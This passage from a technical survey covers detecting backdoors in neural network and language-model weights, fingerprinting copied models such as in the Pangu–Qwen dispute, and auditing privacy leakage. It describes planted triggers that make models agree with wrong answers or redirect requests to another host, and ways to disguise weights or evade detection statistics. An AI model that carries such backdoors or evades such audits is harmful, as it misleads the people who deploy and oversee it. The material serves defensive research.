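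The choice of examples can reverse the result. The weight directions involved in memorizing a passage look sharp when curvature is measured on that passage alone, but flat when it is measured on a large sample of ordinary text. Two models must therefore be compared on the same examples, and a test for memorization needs comparison passages of similar length and difficulty.

Curvature also depends on the loss function. With cross-entropy, the curvature with respect to a two-class model's score shrinks as the model grows more confident, while with half the squared error of the score it is always 1.

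For both losses, the Gauss–Newton term, which supplies most of the Hessian's largest eigenvalues, doesn't depend on the labels. Swapping two labels throughout a test set would lower a good classifier's measured accuracy but leave this term unchanged. So a sharpness measure based mainly on this term can't distinguish a confident correct answer from a confident wrong one.

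## Tests on models with planted backdoors

Prakash and Martin couldn't say whether the correlation traps in OpenAI's gpt-oss models indicate a fault, because nobody knows what faults those models have. Researchers who plant a backdoor know that the model has a fault and can confirm it by giving the model the trigger. They can then count how many backdoored models a diagnostic detects and how many clean ones it wrongly flags.

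The count is reliable only if the models are labelled correctly. Poisoned training sometimes fails to install a backdoor, so researchers have to check that each backdoor works. Models labelled clean can also have learned shortcuts that act like backdoors, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Even with correct labels, a good score is evidence only about the kinds of backdoor that the researchers planted.

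### The TrojAI tests

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojAI, a multi-year US intelligence research programme that tested backdoor detectors on this principle. Its test team built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with 9 billion parameters.

In each round, competing teams received labelled models for developing a detector. They then submitted their detectors to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran them without a network connection on withheld models. This prevented teams from inspecting the test models by hand, but they could submit repeatedly and see their scores, so they could still tune a detector to the test set to some extent.

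The team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), including Mahoney, summarized each layer by the mean, spread and extremes of its weights, several norms, the stable rank and the largest singular values. They then trained a standard classifier, such as a random forest, on labelled models to learn which combinations of these statistics indicate a backdoor. The method needs no input data, but it needs many models known to be clean or backdoored.

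| Task | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Cross-entropy measures the quality of the detector's probabilities, and lower is better. A detector that always answered 50% would score 0.69. In the last malware round, the ICSI detector ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was above 0.69 because it was sometimes confidently wrong.

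These scores don't show how much the spectrum contributes, since the classifier combined spectral and ordinary statistics. A team from SRI International gave its classifier only histograms of each layer's weights and eigenvalues, and its submissions scored between 0.67 and 0.98 on five tasks. On small networks for detecting malicious PDF files, replacing the histograms with the full weight matrices raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.80, so the histograms omitted useful information.

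Another method applied logistic regression to the individual weights after subtracting those of a reference model. Its AUC was 0.89 or higher in five of six rounds, but only 0.52 for object detection, where a competing method reached 0.93. Without the subtraction, the AUC in a question-answering round fell from 0.97 to 0.90.

Comparing individual weights makes sense only if each position has the same role in every model. This is roughly true of models fine-tuned from one base, but not of networks trained from different random weights, because their neurons can end up in any order. On a set of digit classifiers trained this way, the method's AUC was only 0.54. Sorting the entries of each matrix by size before comparing them raised it to 0.87. But sorting discards positions, and for fine-tuned ResNets it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. Singular values avoid the ordering problem because reordering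 a layer's neurons doesn't change them.

### Model size and the supply of reference models

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, and much worse on large, complex architectures. The ICSI team found that detection accuracy fell as model size increased, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. The team attributes this to the spare capacity of large networks, which allows many small changes to add up to a backdoor without any of them standing out.

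The team also points out a confounder. Larger models have more layers and therefore more statistics, so a classifier needs more labelled models to learn from, but TrojAI supplied fewer at the largest sizes because each is expensive to make. One sentiment-classification round had 1,656 training models, while the two detection rounds for large language models had 12 and 11.

Suppose a team has six clean and five backdoored models and computes 1,000 statistics that are pure noise. Each statistic has a 2/462 probability of separating the two groups perfectly, so about four of the 1,000 will do so by chance. A detector built on those four would look perfect in development and fail on new models. We therefore can't tell from the TrojAI results how much of the decline comes from model size and how much from having so few examples.

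Trigger inversion runs the model to search for an input that activates the backdoor. It was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew, but it takes far more computation.

### Five statistics for each part of a LoRA adapter

A LoRA adapter is easier to check for backdoors than a whole model because the file contains only the correction BA. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) tests whether the spectrum of this correction reveals a backdoor.

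They compute five statistics for each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in one late layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. Four of the five come from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the correction:

- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the Frobenius norm;
- the share of the largest value, E = σ₁/Σσᵢ;
- the entropy, H = −Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ, where πᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ.

The last statistic is the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high if a few entries are much larger than the rest. The table shows the spectral statistics for two small corrections.

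| Singular values | σ₁ | Frobenius norm | E | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 4.69 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| 6, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 6 | 6.12 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The second correction is more concentrated, with a higher E and a lower H. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect backdoored adapters to look more like this second correction, because a rule that links one trigger to one response is simple and can dominate a few directions.

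The test used three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, each with 400 benign adapters trained on eight datasets and 100 poisoned adapters with two types of trigger. A logistic regression classifier used the 20 numbers to distinguish the two groups. For each base model, it correctly classified all 100 held-out adapters, 50 benign and 50 poisoned.

A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of benign adapters would still flag none in a sample of 50 about 8% of the time, so the sample leaves some room for error. The held-out adapters also closely resembled the calibration set, with the same two types of trigger and benign adapters from four of the same eight datasets. The test therefore shows that the detector works on new adapters of familiar kinds, but not that it would detect an unfamiliar backdoor or avoid flagging an adapter trained on an unusual benign task.

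The shape of the spectrum was more informative than its scale. When each statistic was used alone and averaged over the four matrices, E and H had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.83, compared with 0.57 to 0.65 for σ₁ and the Frobenius norm. The best single statistic for the Llama model, however, was kurtosis, which is not a spectral measure and had an AUC of 0.98. The best statistic differed between the three base models, and each model needed its own calibrated detector.

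### When a threshold stops working

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested whether a threshold carries over to other adapters. The adapters classify prompts as attacks or harmless, and the backdoor makes them label attacks as harmless. Lelle measured the Frobenius norm of the adapter's correction to each of 196 matrices, adjusted it for matrix size, and took the standard deviation across the matrices. For Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, this standard deviation perfectly separated 4 clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones at rank 16.

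In the table, the threshold for adapters of other ranks is 1.052, the highest clean value at rank 16. Values are in units of 0.0001.

| Adapter rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | Flags none |
| 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | Flags all poisoned, no clean |
| 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | Flags all, including clean |

The statistic separates the groups at every rank, but its values all shift with rank, so one threshold may not work for every rank. This is compatible with the finding by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues that rank had only a modest effect on how separable their adapters were, since they measured separability and not whether a threshold carries over. An examiner can usually read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and calibrate the threshold for it.

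Four clean adapters are also too few to set a threshold reliably. If the threshold is the highest of four clean values, a fifth clean adapter from the same process has a one-in-five chance of exceeding it.

The same statistic failed more seriously on a larger model. Its AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.645 on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and none of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. These figures come from Lelle's norm statistics, with four clean adapters at each model size. Later work cites them as evidence that weight-based detection of poisoned adapters gets worse as models grow, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test the 20-number detector above 3 billion parameters.

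At 1.5 billion parameters, poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters. At 7 billion, the shift was only about a quarter of that standard deviation, and the random seed used for training affected the statistic more than poisoning did. Some of the 7-billion-parameter adapters had barely functioning backdoors, but the statistic also failed to detect effective ones. With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 96% of the time, yet the statistic averaged 0.613, the same as in clean adapters.

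On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, this statistic failed too (AUC 0.56), while the average norm perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. A useless statistic would rank all three poisoned adapters above all three clean ones one time in 20 by chance. Because there were 19 statistics to choose from, this result needs repeating on more adapters.

The evidence is mixed on whether backdoors concentrate the correction in a few directions. Lelle also rejects this idea, because several measures of concentration performed near chance. But in the same experiment, the average entropy in the feed-forward matrices had an AUC of 0.92 and was lower in poisoned adapters, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues would expect. The studies also examined different matrices, backdoors and tasks.

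### Recovering the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers part of the trigger from fully fine-tuned models without running the suspect model. This gives an examiner more to investigate than a score alone.

Khilar trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The backdoored versions agree with the user if the prompt begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". To find the trigger, Khilar takes the difference D between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a clean fine-tuned model. For each token in the vocabulary, Khilar uses the base model to compute the vector x that the matrix's layer would receive when the model reads that token. The length of Dx measures how differently the two fine-tuned models treat the token at that layer.

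Ranking tokens by this length doesn't work, because any fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens more than to others. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the same lengths for pairs of clean models and standardizes:

$$z(k)=\frac{a(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

where a(k) is the length for the suspect, averaged over related matrices, and μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for the clean pairs. Suppose one token has a length of 10 in the suspect and a clean average of 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is 1. Another has a length of only 3, but its clean average is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so its z is 8 and it ranks far higher.

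For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. The method identified an exact piece of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2. In a smaller comparison of three cases, the standardized score succeeded in all three and the raw length failed in all three. Standardizing required six clean fine-tuned models and no poisoned ones, whereas the adapter detector needed 100 poisoned examples.

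The 14 models contain six different triggers, each repeated with different random seeds. Khilar fixed the statistic before creating these triggers, although experiments with two of them influenced the choice of layers. All the models perform the same artificial task, and one in eight training examples contained the trigger. None has more than 0.5 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the method would still work after the increase in model size that made Lelle's statistic fail.

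An eigenvalue histogram could not replace this calculation, because the length depends on the input directions vᵢ of D as well as on its singular values σᵢ:

$$\lVert Dx\rVert^2=\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,(v_i\cdot x)^2.$$

*Watch the Weights*, a 2025 method by Zhong and Raghunathan, also uses the singular directions of ΔW. Khilar reports that it flagged 56–100% of prompts that activated a backdoor, with at most 1% false positives. It classifies prompts rather than models, and Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that it can detect only behaviours that appear in its calibration data. An examiner who doesn't have the trigger therefore can't rely on it to rule out a backdoor before a model is used.

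### Asking a language model to review the change

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, uses a language model to interpret the weight difference. The models tested are versions of the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. When the trigger appears, a backdoored version writes code that sends the request to a different host, for example one ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

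A fixed script summarizes the weight change ΔW on one page with two tables. The first lists the vocabulary tokens that align best with the leading singular vectors of the change in each layer. The second shows which words the change in the last feed-forward block promotes at each token taken from sample answers. On one backdoored model's page, the change promotes "invalid" where "test" would normally appear, which happened in none of 22 clean fine-tuned models. The reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reads this page along with a short statement of what the fine-tuning was meant to change.

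The second table exists partly because the singular vectors missed too much. In three models Bulut used for development, the 16 leading vectors accounted for only 15–19% of the squared size of the change in a typical feed-forward output matrix. They showed both the old and the new ending in only 10 of 17 backdoored models.

Bulut also tried a check that runs the models but needs only twelve passes. The base model and the suspect each process six sample tasks with their correct answers, without the trigger. The same reviewer then reads a list of words that the suspect makes more likely than the base model does. The table shows how many models the reviewer flagged with each kind of page.

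| Models | Page from the weights | Page from running the models |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, full fine-tuning | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The reviewer described the altered host correctly in all 40 detected models. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the change, the reviewer flagged none of the 47 models, compared with 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. The reviewer was clearly relying on the rows that showed the change. Its false-positive rate of about 2% is low, but how much that rate matters in practice depends on how rare backdoors are.

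The task may not need a language model. A short script that looks for unfamiliar words where a host or path belongs had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on cases that should and shouldn't be flagged) of 88.8%, compared with 92.8% for the reviewer. The 97.5% confidence interval for the difference, from −0.2 to 9.2 points, includes zero. The weights also had no demonstrated advantage over the twelve-pass check, which found more of the fully fine-tuned backdoors, although the difference was not statistically significant, and did far better on adapters.

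Detection failed on the adapters because they changed only attention matrices, which left the table for the last feed-forward block empty. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found a signal in attention matrices, but they had trained their detector on poisoned examples, which Bulut's reviewer did not have.

Detection also depended on the type of backdoor. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to an ending Bulut hadn't used when designing the page, but only 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of the host name. Another language model proposed two further kinds of harmful change, and the reviewer flagged 2 of 16 models with them. In a small trial on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of 27 clean ones. This is some evidence that detection doesn't steadily decline with model size, though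 this Gemma model is still much smaller than the one on which Lelle's detector failed.

### A correlate is not a mechanism

All these methods look for a correlate of a backdoor, a property of the weights that differs between backdoored and clean models. A correlate may not be part of the mechanism, the set of weights that makes the trigger work. To find out whether it is, researchers have to change the weights that show the correlate, or their outputs, and see whether the trigger still works.

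Khilar restored all the weights that the scan had examined to their values in the base model, and the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. One model had lost its backdoor during further training, but the scan still ranked its trigger first. The weights can contain evidence that a model was trained on a trigger without showing whether the backdoor still works or where it is.

Lelle found a similar mismatch within the feed-forward layers. Poisoning enlarged the correction most in the gate matrices, by 2.9%, compared with 1.9% in the down matrices, which write each block's result back into the model. But the down matrices mattered more to the backdoor when Lelle ran a poisoned adapter and replaced some outputs in four neighbouring layers with those from a clean adapter. Replacing the down matrices' outputs cut the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 3% at best, while replacing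 the gate matrices' outputs cut it to 10%. This test used one clean and one poisoned adapter, so the order could differ in other adapters.

A correlate can still be good enough for detection, provided that it comes from the backdoor and not from another difference between the clean and backdoored models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues specify the datasets used to train their benign adapters, but describe the poisoned adapters only by trigger type and poisoning rate. If the poisoned adapters learned a narrower range of tasks, the detector could partly be detecting the difference in tasks. Lelle reduced this risk by training both groups on the same examples and adding poisoned examples only for the backdoored group.

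Differences in training settings can also cause false alarms. Khilar's unadjusted detection score flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. With each model's weight change rescaled to a typical size, the score no longer flagged those two and still detected every backdoored model in that test. An adversary who knows which statistic an examiner uses can evade detection by it.

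## Detecting copied models and privacy leakage from weights

Khilar and Bulut looked for backdoors in the difference between a suspect model's weights and a related model's. This requires knowing where the suspect model came from, but some developers present a modified public model as one they trained from scratch. Weights can also reveal something about the training data, which matters to anyone who wants to release a model trained on confidential records.

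### Why large singular values can survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W to W + ΔW, which moves each singular value by at most the largest singular value of ΔW. If that limit is 0.1, a singular value of 10 changes by at most 1%, while one of 0.2 can change by half. Small updates therefore leave the largest singular values nearly unchanged. Longer training can also have this effect, as in Borodin and colleagues' OLMo 2 models, where it mainly rotated the singular vectors.

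A fingerprint must also differ between unrelated models, and random initial weights don't ensure this. Two untrained matrices with the same shape and variance have nearly the same Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, whatever their random seeds. Differences between trained models' spectra come mostly from the data and training settings, so two developers who use similar data and settings could get similar spectra without any copying.

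### Comparing two models in *Ghost in the Transformer*

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, use large singular values to test whether one language model derives from another. The test has to allow for disguises. Apart from an adjustment for word position, an attention layer's query matrix W_q and key matrix W_k affect the output only through the product W_qᵀW_k. Someone who multiplies W_q by 10 and divides W_k by 10 changes the singular values of both matrices but not the model's answers. More generally, for an invertible matrix P,

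$$(PW_q)^{\top}(P^{\top})^{-1}W_k=W_q^{\top}P^{\top}(P^{\top})^{-1}W_k=W_q^{\top}W_k.$$

The same cancellation protects W_oW_v, the product of the output and value matrices. A layer's fingerprint consists of the singular values of these two products. When Wang and colleagues disguised a Llama 2 chat model, comparing the four matrices separately gave a similarity to the original of only 0.26, while comparing the products gave 0.976, the highest score the method allows.

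The proof covers only changes inside the attention layer. Many models multiply each input coordinate by a learned scale factor just before that layer, and someone could move part of those factors into the query, key and value matrices. The model's outputs would stay the same, but the products' singular values could change. An examiner can undo this by multiplying all the scale factors into the matrices before comparing models.

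The comparison then has four steps:

1. For each product, keep only the largest singular values. Their number is the effective rank, here e raised to the entropy of the singular values, which equals n if there are n equal values. If two layers differ, use the smaller number for both.
2. Rescale the values so that the largest is 1 and the smallest is 0, and average the squared differences.
3. Match the layers of the two models in order, skipping layers in the deeper model where that helps.
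4. Average the distances between matched layers and convert the result to a similarity score.

The first step allows for models of different widths, and the third allows for different depths. Suppose we want to test whether a two-layer model is a pruned version of a three-layer one, and the distances between their layers are as follows.

| | Deep model, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
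| Shallow model, layer 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Shallow model, layer 2 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

Matching the first two layers of each model gives a total distance of 0.010. Matching the shallow model's second layer to the deep model's third gives a total distance of 0.002, plus a penalty of 0.002 for the skipped layer. The second option has the lower total, 0.004, and its average distance is 0.001. In the real tests, a 1.3-billion-parameter model pruned from Llama 2 7B scored 0.89, above the cutoff of 0.85.

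### How often the fingerprint is wrong

Wang and colleagues list 55 pairs of models, each made up of Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B and another model. In 39 pairs the other model is a fine-tuned, pruned, merged, expanded or disguised version of the first, and in 16 it is unrelated. The method's F1 score, which penalizes both missed copies and false matches, was 0.987, equivalent to about one error. A simpler version, which correlates the two models' average rescaled singular values across depth, scored 0.973, or about two errors. But calling every pair related would score 0.83. The cutoffs were also the ones that gave the best F1 on these same pairs.

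With the cutoffs fixed, both versions classified 12 further pairs correctly, but only four of those pairs were unrelated. A method that wrongly flags one unrelated pair in five as related would still classify all four correctly 41% of the time. One unrelated pair, involving MiniMA-3B, scored 0.6097 on the simpler version, just under its cutoff of 0.61. The main version gave it a score of 0, which is a good reason to use both.

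### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B into its Pangu Pro MoE model, that is, expanding the smaller trained model into a larger one and continuing to train it. Huawei's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), describes a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward blocks and uses only a few for each token.

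The evidence was a simple statistic. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, computed the standard deviation of the entries in each attention matrix, layer by layer, and correlated the resulting curves between models. For an N-by-M matrix whose entries average about zero, this is also a spectral statistic, since

$$\text{standard deviation}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{NM}\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

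The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7, though some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. Yoon and colleagues also showed that a model Alibaba had openly upcycled kept a curve very similar to its base model's.

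Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. Alibaba did not immediately comment, and Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI. The accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code, according to zhangxinyue's (2025) *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*. Huawei said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Reused code would explain the notice but not similar weights. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* describes a similar allegation from an anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu, on which Huawei declined to comment.

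Some critics argued that standard deviations can't establish copying. A high correlation is easier to get than it seems, because neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 3, 4, 6, 9 have a correlation of 0.985 only because both rise.

In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested the statistic on harder comparisons. The scores for independently trained models overlapped with those for models of different sizes from the same series, which share a recipe but not weights. In the listed examples, models fine-tuned from the same base scored at least 0.999. Pangu's 0.927 is lower, as one would expect after upcycling and trillions of tokens of further training, but it is also near the top of the range for separately trained Qwen models.

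Zhang and Goldstein (2025) report 99.6% accuracy for the same statistic on an existing benchmark in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*. The two results are compatible because accuracy depends on how similar the models in each unrelated pair are. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, draws its unrelated pairs mostly from different families, which are easier to tell apart.

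Chen and colleagues get better separation by correlating Frobenius norms instead of standard deviations. For any one type of matrix, though, the Frobenius norm is the standard deviation times a constant, so both give the same correlation. The improvement probably comes from also including the feed-forward matrices.

*Ghost in the Transformer* is a second test because it rescales the singular values and compares only the shapes of the spectra. Pangu was again close to Qwen2.5 14B. The table lists the underlying distances, converted back from the scores.

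| Pair | Similarity score | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5 14B | 0.93 | 0.0011 |
| Cutoff for a related pair | 0.85 | 0.0020 |
| Llama 2 13B and Qwen1.5 14B | 0.78 | 0.0024 |

The last pair, from Meta and Alibaba, is only narrowly classified as unrelated. The Pangu result is evidence of a connection, but this near miss shows that the margin for error is small. Wang and colleagues say that confirming the connection requires further evidence.

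Matching directions would be much stronger evidence than matching singular values, because independently initialized models would not be expected to share them. Zhang and Goldstein look for the rotation that best maps one model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent words or parts of words) onto the other's, using tokens that both vocabularies contain. If one model derives from the other and nobody has disguised it, the rotation should be close to the identity matrix. With 4,096 coordinates, the identity has a trace of 4,096, while a random rotation typically has a trace of about 1 in absolute value. The test also searches for reordered coordinates and corrects its p-value for all 4,096! possible orders. Even with this correction, a trace of about 245 is enough for a p-value below 1%. The cutoff comes from random matrix theory, so it doesn't need to be tuned on known pairs.

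### Testing for exposed training records

A provenance test measures the distance between two sets of weights. Identical weights have a distance of zero, and an examiner can use unrelated public models to estimate the distances expected without copying. A privacy audit has only one set of weights, so the examiner cannot interpret an average stable rank of 300, for example, without values from similar models whose leakage is known.

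Researchers measure leakage by running membership inference attacks on the model. An easy record has a low loss whether or not it was in the training set, so the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) trains similar networks, called shadow models, with and without the record and fits a Gaussian to each group's losses on it. Suppose the losses average 1 with the record and 3 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. A loss of 1.5 on the audited model is then about 2.7 times as likely if the record was in the training set as if it wasn't.

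Preen and Smith asked whether weight spectra could predict the result of this attack. They trained 44 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 44 on Volkert, a tabular dataset of 58,310 records, combining 11 architectures with two learning rates and two weight decay settings. LiRA used 64 shadow models. If every network needs its own set, the attack requires training 2,816 extra networks per dataset, so a substitute that needs less computation would be valuable.

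The table gives Spearman correlations with the attack's AUC and with the share of training records it finds at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Metric | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, Volkert | Low false positives, CIFAR-10 | Low false positives, Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| α | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Log α-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Generalization gap | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
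| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.37 |

On both datasets, stable rank predicts the AUC better than the generalization gap does. On Volkert the advantage is small relative to the uncertainty. With 44 networks, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.60 runs from roughly 0.37 to 0.76.

### Stable rank as a stand-in for model size

These networks are 512 to 4,096 units wide, and stable rank rises with width even in untrained matrices. Larger networks also have more capacity to memorize. Preen and Smith suggest that stable rank mainly reflects capacity here. Stable rank also rose with test accuracy, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.57, although heavy-tail theory associates a lower stable rank with better generalization. An effect of size would explain both results.

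They don't report how well parameter count alone predicts leakage. If parameter count had a correlation of 0.90 with both stable rank and the AUC on CIFAR-10, the 0.87 correlation between stable rank and the AUC would shrink to 0.32 among networks of equal size. Comparing networks within one architecture would remove most of the effect of size, but each architecture has only four networks per dataset.

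### Why the signs change at low false-positive rates

A model can leak a little information about every training record or a lot about a few. Suppose that training raises every training record's attack score by half a standard deviation in model A. In model B, 2% of the training records are fully exposed, and the rest are indistinguishable from records that weren't used in training.

| | AUC | Records found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
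|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.64 | 0.5% |
| Model B | 0.51 | 2.1% |

Model A has the higher AUC, but an attacker can confidently identify four times as many records in model B. A metric that tracks slight memorization across the whole dataset can therefore be uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, with the exposure of unusual records. The low-rate measure is also noisy because CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so the ten with the highest attack scores determine the threshold.

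α and the log α-norm have negative correlations at the low rate on both datasets. Lower values, which WeightWatcher usually treats as signs of quality, went with more exposed records. An examiner who used these metrics to choose the better model could therefore also be choosing the leakier one.

### What held-out networks would test

Preen and Smith combined the gap with the logarithm of stable rank to predict the AUC, and obtained an R² of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.62 on Volkert. For the low-rate measure, the best combinations reached only 0.19 and 0.16. They scored all of these formulas on the same networks used to fit them, which tends to overstate accuracy on new networks. Choosing the best metric for each measure after seeing the correlations adds to this bias. A stricter test would fit a formula to ten architectures and predict leakage in the eleventh, or fit it on one dataset and apply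 it to the other.

Their results already show how the second test could fail. They called a network high-risk if the attack found more than 1.5% of its training records at the low false-positive rate. Stable rank separated high-risk networks from the others with an AUC of 0.67 on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs, but 0.29 on Volkert, which contains tabular data. An examiner who learned from CIFAR-10 that a high stable rank indicates high risk would rank the safer network as riskier in 71% of comparisons between a high-risk network and another network on Volkert. The log α-norm was more consistent, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.70, but setting a warning threshold for it would still require results from attacks on networks of the same kind.

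## What an outside auditor can conclude from a spectral report

What an auditor can conclude from a spectrum depends on what they can compare it with. Few auditors have privacy-attack results for dozens of similar networks, or hundreds of models with known backdoors.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a 70-billion-parameter chat model that a small company has posted on Hugging Face. The company says it fine-tuned a well-known base model. The hospital hires an auditor, who starts with the weight file and later obtains more material. The model has 80 layers with seven weight matrices each, so there are 560 spectra.

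| What the auditor has | What the auditor can compute | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | ESDs, α, stable rank, outliers, correlation traps, shuffled copies | Certain layers look unusual and deserve testing |
| Weights, base model and reference fine-tunes | Size, spectrum and directions of ΔW; provenance tests | The model derives from this base, and its training changed it more, or differently, than the reference training did |
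| Weights and data | Accuracy, refusal rates, trigger searches, Hessians, privacy attacks | The model behaves in a stated way on the inputs tested |

### Weights alone

With only the weight file, the auditor can find layers that still look random or whose α is far from their neighbours', and can inspect singular vectors. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) decomposes the output layer, which gives every token a score, and lists the tokens most strongly associated with each singular vector. This takes five lines of code and turned up ethically concerning vocabulary, so the paper calls it a "viable safety auditing tool". But any model that can process offensive text has to represent offensive words. The auditor can use the list to choose test prompts, but it doesn't show how the model would answer them.

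A normal-looking spectrum is weak evidence that a model even works. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, added random noise to the base version of Qwen3 0.6B, scaled to match the size of the change from the developer's post-training. The effective rank of the weights changed by only 0.5%, but the share of grade-school math problems the model solved fell from 59.5% to below 5%.

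### Same behaviour, different spectra

The spectra of individual matrices can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Wang and colleagues' fingerprint allows for this, because an attention head's scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product, which is W_QW_Kᵀ when inputs are written as rows. Let A be any invertible matrix and A^(−T) the transpose of its inverse. Replacing W_Q with W_QA and W_K with W_KA^(−T) leaves the product unchanged, and so leaves every score unchanged, provided that nothing else is done to the query and key before the head compares them.

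For a small case, let W_Q and W_K both be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, and let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{-\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the query's input is (1, 2) and the key's input is (3, 1), the original score is their dot product, 3 + 2 = 5. The new query is (10, 2) and the new key is (0.3, 1), so the score is again 3 + 2 = 5. But the singular values of W_Q have changed from 1 and 1 to 10 and 1, and those of W_K to 1 and 0.1. The stable rank of each matrix has dropped from 2 to 1.01.

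Many current models restrict the choice of A. Some rotate each pair of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the word's position. A must then commute with the rotations, but it can still stretch each pair by a different factor, which changes both spectra. Other models rescale every query and key to a standard length before comparing them. In those models, multiplying one head's W_Q by 10 has practically no effect on the scores, but doing this to only some heads changes the shape of the full matrix's spectrum.

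Without such rescaling, an auditor can compute the spectra of each head's invariant products, W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O (value times output). The Marchenko–Pastur law doesn't describe a product of two random matrices, so the noise baseline has to come from multiplying random matrices of the same shapes.

In ordinary training, nobody chooses A to mislead anyone, so α can still track quality among similarly trained models. An auditor with a single unfamiliar model can't assume that it was trained like the others.

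### Adding the base model and reference fine-tunes

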